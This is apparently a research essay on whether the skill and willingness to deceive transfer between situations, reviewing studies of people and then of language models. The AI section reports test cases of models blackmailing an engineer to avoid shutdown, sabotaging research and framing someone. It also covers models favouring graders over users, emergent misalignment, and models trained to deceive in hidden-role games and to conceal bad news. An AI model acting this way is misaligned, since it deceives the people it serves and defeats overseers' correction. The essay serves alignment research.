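The two years of practice added 5 points at work and 1 point at home, so only a fifth of the benefit transferred. The rest of both scores came from the seller's manner, which didn't depend on the job. A researcher who met the seller only after the two years would see 70% and 66% and might think that nearly all the skill had carried over. A high correlation like Frank and Ekman's is therefore compatible with almost no transfer.

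### Practice without expertise

Kenrick asked whether lying is a skill in the way chess or surgery is. According to the theory Kenrick tested, experts in every field have a lot of practice, perform consistently over time and in different situations, judge their own performance accurately, and adapt when they get feedback. The four studies included face-to-face interviews and lies written online.

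The best liars did show an effect of practice, but lying a lot was not enough to make someone an expert. Kenrick concludes that expertise takes focused, strategic use of lying. That would better describe a seller who thinks about why a buyer walked away than one who tells every buyer the same story. Most people also practise little. Wright and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Serota and others, which found that about 5% of people tell half of all lies.

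Expert liars also judged more accurately how well they had done, though adjusting to feedback was the hardest part of expertise for them. Kenrick says people learn to lie in a "wicked" environment, psychologists' term for one where feedback is too scarce or misleading to learn from. A car forecourt gives clearer feedback than most places, because a buyer either buys the car or leaves. But a buyer may leave because of the price, and the seller may wrongly blame the lie.

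Kenrick found that performance depended on the situation, which doesn't fit the usual picture of expertise well. Unlike a strong chess player, who remains strong in an unfamiliar room, a good liar in one setting may be mediocre in another. It is therefore risky to infer from the seller's success at deceiving buyers that the seller will deceive the family too. However, the evidence on practice is weakened by Kenrick's reliance on people's own reports of how often they lie. Frequent liars may misreport this, and they may also differ from other people in ways that affect how well they lie.

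### Children who cheat on one test and not another

In the 1920s the American psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied willingness to deceive by giving about 11,000 schoolchildren many chances to cheat, lie or steal without apparent risk. In one test, children marked their own exam papers after the answers had been secretly copied by the researchers, who could then detect any changes. In others, the children reported their own scores in athletic contests, did tests at home with no one watching, or handled coins that they could have kept.

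Few children were always honest or always dishonest. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.23, which is weak. If half of the children cheated on each test, a child who cheated on one would have about a 62% chance of cheating on another, compared with about 38% for a child who didn't. Tests of the same kind of cheating correlated more strongly than tests in different settings. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a set of habits tied to particular situations, and that a child behaves consistently to the extent that the situations share elements. This closely resembles Thorndike's theory of transfer.

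Later researchers thought Hartshorne and May had overstated how much children's honesty depends on the situation. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed their more reliable tests and found that a single factor could account for roughly 35% to 43% of the variation in scores. He argued that children have a modest general tendency to be honest or dishonest, in addition to what they have learned about particular situations.

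Part of the disagreement is about how much to expect from a single test. One occasion says little about a child, just as one question says little about a pupil's maths. Statisticians have a formula for how well the total of *k* tests would agree with the total of another *k* similar ones, if the average correlation between single tests is *r*:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If single tests correlate at *r* = 0.23, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that two sets of ten tests will correlate at 2.3 / 3.07, or about 0.75. Hartshorne and May wrote that ten tests would predict a child's average behaviour in ten similar situations, even though one test could not predict another. Someone who knows that the seller lies in many areas of life can therefore make a decent guess about how honest the seller is overall, but knowing only about the rust helps very little in predicting whether the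 seller will lie to a spouse.

Research with modern personality tests supports both the view that dishonesty is a stable trait and the view that it depends on the situation. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies of dishonest behaviour, building on earlier evidence that people who score high on the trait Honesty-Humility cheat less. Markowitz (2021) gave 114 people a chance to cheat for gain in a situation that either encouraged or discouraged it. Both personality and the situation predicted who cheated, but the effect of personality varied with the situation. Data from another 5,757 people, collected by several laboratories, supported this.

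Even a reputation for lying may not predict much in a new setting. In *Lying in children as a function of adult monitoring*, 11 of 13 children were completely honest, and those with a history of frequent lying did no worse than the others. The children may have sensed that adults were checking on them, which would show how much the setting matters. But a study of only 13 children could have missed a large difference between frequent liars and the rest.

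### Lies that grow and lies that don't

A person's willingness to lie can also change with repetition, and the purpose seems to matter. Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) studied this in *The brain adapts to dishonesty* with 80 adults aged 18 to 65, according to Live Science's *Lies Breed Lies*. Participants saw photographs of glass jars full of pennies and advised a partner, played by an actor, on how much money each jar held. They thought the partner trusted them to help make an accurate estimate. In a baseline condition they had no reason to mislead the partner, so the researchers could measure how far each person's advice departed from an honest guess.

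The researchers then varied who gained from bad advice. Depending on the trial, an overestimate paid the participant at the partner's expense, paid both, or paid only one without affecting the other. People lied most when both gained. They also lied when only the partner gained, but PBS reports that this dishonesty stayed constant. Dishonesty grew over time only when the participants themselves stood to benefit.

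Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* reports that 25 of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers focused on the amygdala, a brain region that responds to emotion. Its response to self-serving dishonesty weakened with repetition, and a larger drop from one decision to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty. Garrett and colleagues interpret this as people getting used to behaving badly. The brain data alone can't establish this, because the amygdala responds to many things and its signal might fall just because the task becomes familiar. A simpler possible explanation for the behaviour is that people gradually learn that nobody will catch them, and have more reason to exploit this when they are the ones who profit.

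The difference between purposes is the most relevant result here, but it needs repeating with more people, because in a sample of this size, dishonesty that looks constant could be rising slowly. If the result holds, a seller on commission may gradually go from keeping quiet about rust to denying it, while one who has only ever sold for charity may not become any more dishonest.

Garrett and colleagues' task needed very little skill, since the partner had no way to check the advice and the participant didn't have to look convincing, so it measured only willingness to lie. It also didn't test what happens when someone who has grown used to lying for gain starts lying for another reason. An experimenter could let people exaggerate for their own profit until a typical exaggeration had grown from £2 to £6 a jar, and then have the money go to a charity instead. If they stayed at £6 while people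 new to the task began at £2, their willingness would have carried over to the new purpose. If they dropped back to £2, it would have been tied to their own gain.

### How the two combine

Skill and willingness can carry over to different degrees, and an outsider who counts successful deceptions sees only their combined effect:

$$\text{successful lies} = \text{chances to lie} \times \text{share taken} \times \text{share believed}$$

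Suppose the car seller has 20 chances to lie in each of the three cases, with the following shares. These numbers are also invented.

| Case | Share of chances taken | Share of lies believed | Successful lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: selling for commission | 90% | 70% | 12.6 |
| B: selling for charity | 50% | 70% | 7.0 |
| C: hiding an illness from family | 20% | 60% | 2.4 |

In case B, the seller lies as convincingly as ever, and the whole drop comes from reluctance to lie when given the chance. In case C, the seller keeps about 86% of the skill (60 divided by 70) but only about 22% of the willingness (20 divided by 90). The family would hear fewer than a fifth as many successful lies as the buyers, and a researcher who counted only successful lies would wrongly conclude that most of the seller's skill had failed to transfer.

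## How much of this applies to AI models

Researchers can make two identical copies of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and teach only one of them to lie. That's impossible with people, so some experiments that are awkward with them are straightforward with models. It's less clear whether the results from people also hold for models, because models learn differently.

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and the model could learn to deceive at any of them. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it written by people. In fine-tuning, it trains on a far smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to a high reward.

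### Why a model might resemble the seller

The theory of shared elements doesn't depend on anything specific to human brains, so it should apply equally to neural networks. The essay *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* makes the related argument that training is more likely to produce an internal mechanism if it is simple and useful in every training task.

One experiment suggests that language models also transfer skills best between similar tasks. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small model on each of six kinds of two-party conversation, such as haggling over a price and scheduling a meeting. Training on one kind helped most with another when the two had a similar structure. People learning text editors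 showed much the same pattern. By this reasoning, a model that had learned to hide a car's faults for a commission should hide them about as well for a charity (case B), because the conversation is the same.

### Why it might not

Someone who starts selling cars has already heard and told some lies, but a language model has trained on more novels about swindlers, court reports of frauds and advice on bluffing at poker than any person could read. It may therefore be able to deceive for most purposes before anyone trains it to deceive for one. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that a model learned in pretraining. If that is right, a model that is rewarded for deceiving buyers and then deceives well for a charity may not have transferred any skill from the first task to the second.

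The psychologists who taught three-year-olds to deceive avoided this problem by choosing children who couldn't yet do it. With a large model, the best available check is to tell an untrained copy to deceive and see how well it does. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measured deception in dialogues, including a house showing, when models were given ordinary instructions, told to deceive, or told to get the best result on the task. How well a model deceives when told to shows its skill, and how often it deceives under ordinary instructions shows its willingness.

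It is also hard to judge how far apart two situations are for a model. Barnett and Ceci's dimensions describe human lives, and some of them, such as physical setting and elapsed time, mean little for a model. Changes that a person would hardly notice, and that a psychologist would probably not code on any of these dimensions, can matter a lot. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests by the AI company Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. It also reports that adding descriptions of software tools to the training conversations, where the tools were of no use, improved the model's behaviour on quite different tests.

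Models can also pick up traits from examples that don't seem to contain them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied fine-tuning on answers written by another model, the teacher. Blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date both passed from teacher to student, and filtering out examples of unwanted behaviour often worked badly. For some small sets of questions, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the behaviour, but deleting the questions didn't. We wouldn't expect a person to pick up a textbook author's unrelated traits in this way. This kind of transfer also makes shared elements much harder to count, since a researcher who reads the examples can't see what the two tasks share.

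People and models may approach the same task differently. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a model changed statements more substantially than people did.

### Bad code and general dishonesty

The trials of chess and memory games suggest that narrow practice has narrow effects. Some narrow training of models has very broad ones.

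In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. But when the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour didn't appear.

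This control comes closer than anything else in the research on models to changing only the purpose. The code was equally bad in both versions, but the reason for writing it differed. The result suggests that the trait that spread was a disposition to harm or mislead people, rather than anything about the code, and that the purpose during training determined whether it spread. It doesn't show whether a skill learned for one purpose works for another, because the researchers measured how often models misbehaved, not how well they did it.

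Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested honesty in particular in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on good or bad answers about code, maths or medicine. They then compared what the model said under ordinary questioning with what it said under pressure. For example, a model might say that a product contains harmful substances, then tell a customer that it's healthy. The table gives the share of cases in which a model deceived on one test. Without fine-tuning, the share was 26.9%.

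| Subject of the fine-tuning | Correct answers | Subtly wrong answers | Severely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Maths | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

Wrong answers led to more deception than correct ones in every row, though sometimes by very little. Judging by the percentages, each model faced fewer than 200 cases, so the 7.6-point difference between the worst medical model and the original could easily be chance. The 12-point difference between severely wrong and correct medical answers is less likely to be. On another test, wrong maths lowered an honesty score from 56.9 to 34.3.

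The effect also varies between models. When only 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained wrong medical answers, Qwen2.5's honesty score fell by 25%, while Llama's fell by 8%. In the deception test, a Llama model trained on data with 5% wrong answers deceived less often than one trained on data with no wrong answers (21.1% against 25.7%). These results concern the models' willingness to deceive, and nobody checked whether a customer would have believed the claim about the product.

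Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the misbehaviour varies so much from question to question. They recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before the narrow fine-tuning, and found that they could use it to predict how the model would score on that question afterwards. They also found a moderate to high overlap between the internal changes that fine-tuning caused on the training questions and on the test questions.

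This may be a first step toward measuring the distance between tasks. Two tasks would be close if training a model on one changed what happens inside it during the other. However, the overlap is visible only after training, and the work deals with misbehaviour. Researchers would have to show separately that the overlap also predicts where a skill carries over.

### Training with reasons

Kutasov and colleagues began with three tests of whether Claude would sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The team first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in very similar situations, but this lowered the rate only to 15%.

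Improving the answers to the same kinds of situation helped much more. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. The team then tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These were much less like the tests, since the assistant had nothing to gain and took no action. Yet 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of advice did as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests.

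The difference was clearer on a broader set of automated audits. Training on near-copies of the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice, which was less like the tests, had the best overall score. This looks like the reverse of the pattern in people, who usually transfer learning more easily between similar tasks.

Distance alone helped little. As the last step in writing the advice, Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. When the team skipped this revision, training on the advice conversations left the misbehaviour rate at 19%, hardly better than no training. So the quality of the reasoning in the examples seems to have mattered most, somewhat as the explanation did for Judd's boys. But the advice may have taught a general character more than any principle.

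Earlier training also affects what a model learns from a given set of examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended behaviour, then gave both identical fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values. A researcher therefore can't predict from the fine-tuning examples alone how broadly a model will generalise what it learns from them.

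Good behaviour can spread as well as bad. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations from health, science and education. The model also improved on several other tests of alignment, which measure how well its behaviour fits what people intend. *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker ones on others. Samyani and Jozdien, who wrote it, suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

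These experiments again measure willingness. A model that stops blackmailing engineers in a test has presumably not forgotten how to write a threatening email.

### Many tasks at once

Varied training may help models as it helped Gick and Holyoak's students, but for a more mechanical reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many tasks.

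An example with invented numbers shows why this could happen. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training. A trick that works in only one task takes 500 rounds to become reliable, and a strategy that works in every task takes 800. If the model trains on one task, it learns the trick first and may then gain little from the strategy. If it trains on ten tasks, each trick gets only 100 rounds, but the strategy still gets all 1,000. A model rewarded for hiding faults in cars, houses and company accounts would then be more likely to learn a general way of hiding faults than one trained only on cars.

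The argument's weak point is its assumption that progress with the strategy in one task counts fully in the other nine. This assumes that the strategy transfers, so the argument can't be used as evidence that it does, only to work out what would follow if it did.

*Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a toy model of the same process, reaches a similar hypothesis about reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn reward instead of just doing the task. It suggests that the less likely a model is to reason this way at first, the more varied its training must be for the habit to become dominant.

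A trait may spread during training without being useful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) followed 15 internal features of a model during reinforcement learning on school maths problems. Features that happened to accompany high rewards at the start tended to become more common, and those that accompanied low rewards rarer, though by differing amounts. Confident bluffing could spread this way if it happened to accompany correct answers.

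Evidence from real training runs is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that the grader of their work wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training did what the grader wanted more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether the variety of their training explains the different results.

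### Learning to deceive in games

The most direct evidence on skill at deception comes from hidden-role games, in which some players win by concealing who they are. In Werewolves, two of the six players are secretly werewolves, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out.

He and colleagues trained models on three of these games and tested them on three others, such as Chameleon, where a player who doesn't know the secret word has to pretend to know it. They first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on winning turns by stronger models. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards that depended on winning.

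On the practised games, the model's win rate against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, rose from 33% to 57% after fine-tuning and 81% after reinforcement learning. On the new games, it went from 39% to 40% and then 54%. These figures flatter the method a little, because He and colleagues report the stage of training at which the new games went best. Ten lighter training runs, all tested at a fixed stage, averaged 75.0% on the practised games and 45.8% on the new ones. Compared with the fine-tuned model, their gain on the new games was a third of their gain on the practised ones:

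$$\frac{45.8 - 39.7}{75.0 - 56.7} = \frac{6.1}{18.3} \approx 33\%$$

This isn't quite the savings score from the text-editor experiment, because nobody trained a model on the new games to see how much it could have improved at them.

The win rates also mix two skills, because the model sometimes took the role of the players in hiding and sometimes that of the players looking for them. The next table separates the two skills over all six games and includes matches against Qwen3.8-27B, which the trained model had not played against before.

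| Side and opponent | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, against the training opponent | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hiding, against a new opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Seeking, against the training opponent | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Seeking, against a new opponent | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much better at fooling the opponent it trained against, but no better at fooling a new one. For the seller, this would be like learning what reassures one particular buyer. Skill at finding the deceivers carried over almost completely. Fine-tuning did help against the new opponent, partly because it made the model's speech less garbled, and perhaps also because the examples came from three different models playing against many others.

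He and colleagues also rated the trained models on 17 competitive games. Most of the improvement came from hidden-role games, and the ratings in bluffing games didn't change significantly. If the models had acquired a general skill at deception, I would expect their bluffing ratings to have improved too.

Longer training made the model worse at new games. Between 180 and 240 rounds, its win rate on the practised games rose from 81% to 86%, but on the new games it fell from 54% to 45%. Playing as spies in Resistance, one of the new games, the model went from 52 wins out of 60 to 27. In Taatgen's theory, late practice adds little to skill at other tasks but doesn't reduce it, whereas this model seems to have lost abilities it had 60 rounds earlier.

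One way of deceiving did carry over from winning games to assisting people. The researchers tested the models on AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news. Fine-tuning on the games cut outright falsehoods from 62% of dialogues to 47%, and after 240 rounds of reinforcement learning they were down to 31%. During the reinforcement learning, concealment and vague answers rose from 27% to 45%, while the share of truthful answers barely changed. The same shift had happened in the games, where players in hiding told fewer checkable lies and more often accused someone they knew to be innocent. The test counted kinds of answer, not whether the listener was misled, so it is weak evidence about skill.

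Rewarding a model for winning doesn't always teach it to play social deduction games. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports erratic results from using such rewards without first fine-tuning on winning play. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at 0.38. Rewarding the parts of the skill separately worked better. One model's accuracy at identifying players' teams in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%, and models learned to sway votes when the reward measured how other players' decisions changed. Combining the two kinds of reward also improved play in full games, as a theory of shared parts would predict.

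Theory of mind, one part of skill at deception, seems to carry over less well in models than in children. Sarangi and Salam (2026), cited by He et al., used reinforcement learning to train small models on theory-of-mind problems. The models improved, but the gains disappeared when the structure of the task changed. The three-year-olds' lessons about pencil boxes, by contrast, carried over to the sweet game.

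All of these game experiments used models that are small by the standards of late 2026. Larger models start with more skill and may have less to gain from training. In tests by He and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the smallest model's win rate on the practised games by 32 percentage points, from 29%, and the largest model's by 21 points, from 42%.

### The charity sale, with copies of a model

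No experiment described here trains a model to deceive for one purpose and then changes only the purpose, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could reward some copies of a model for selling faulty cars to simulated buyers on commission, and reward others for selling the same cars honestly. Every copy would then sell the same cars to the same buyers for a charity.

The researchers would measure skill by telling every copy to hide the faults, then asking the buyer about the gearbox. They would measure willingness by leaving that instruction out. Suppose the honestly trained copies mislead 60% of buyers when told to, whichever purpose they have, and the copies trained to deceive mislead 80% on commission and 78% for the charity. The training then added 20 points for the original purpose and 18 for the new one, so 90% of the benefit carried over. If the honest copies already mislead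 79% of buyers, the training has added almost no skill that could transfer, and the experiment would need buyers who are harder to mislead.

The final test should include some buyers that the trained copies have never met. Based on the hidden-role games, I expect a new buyer to reduce the benefit of the training more than a new purpose would.
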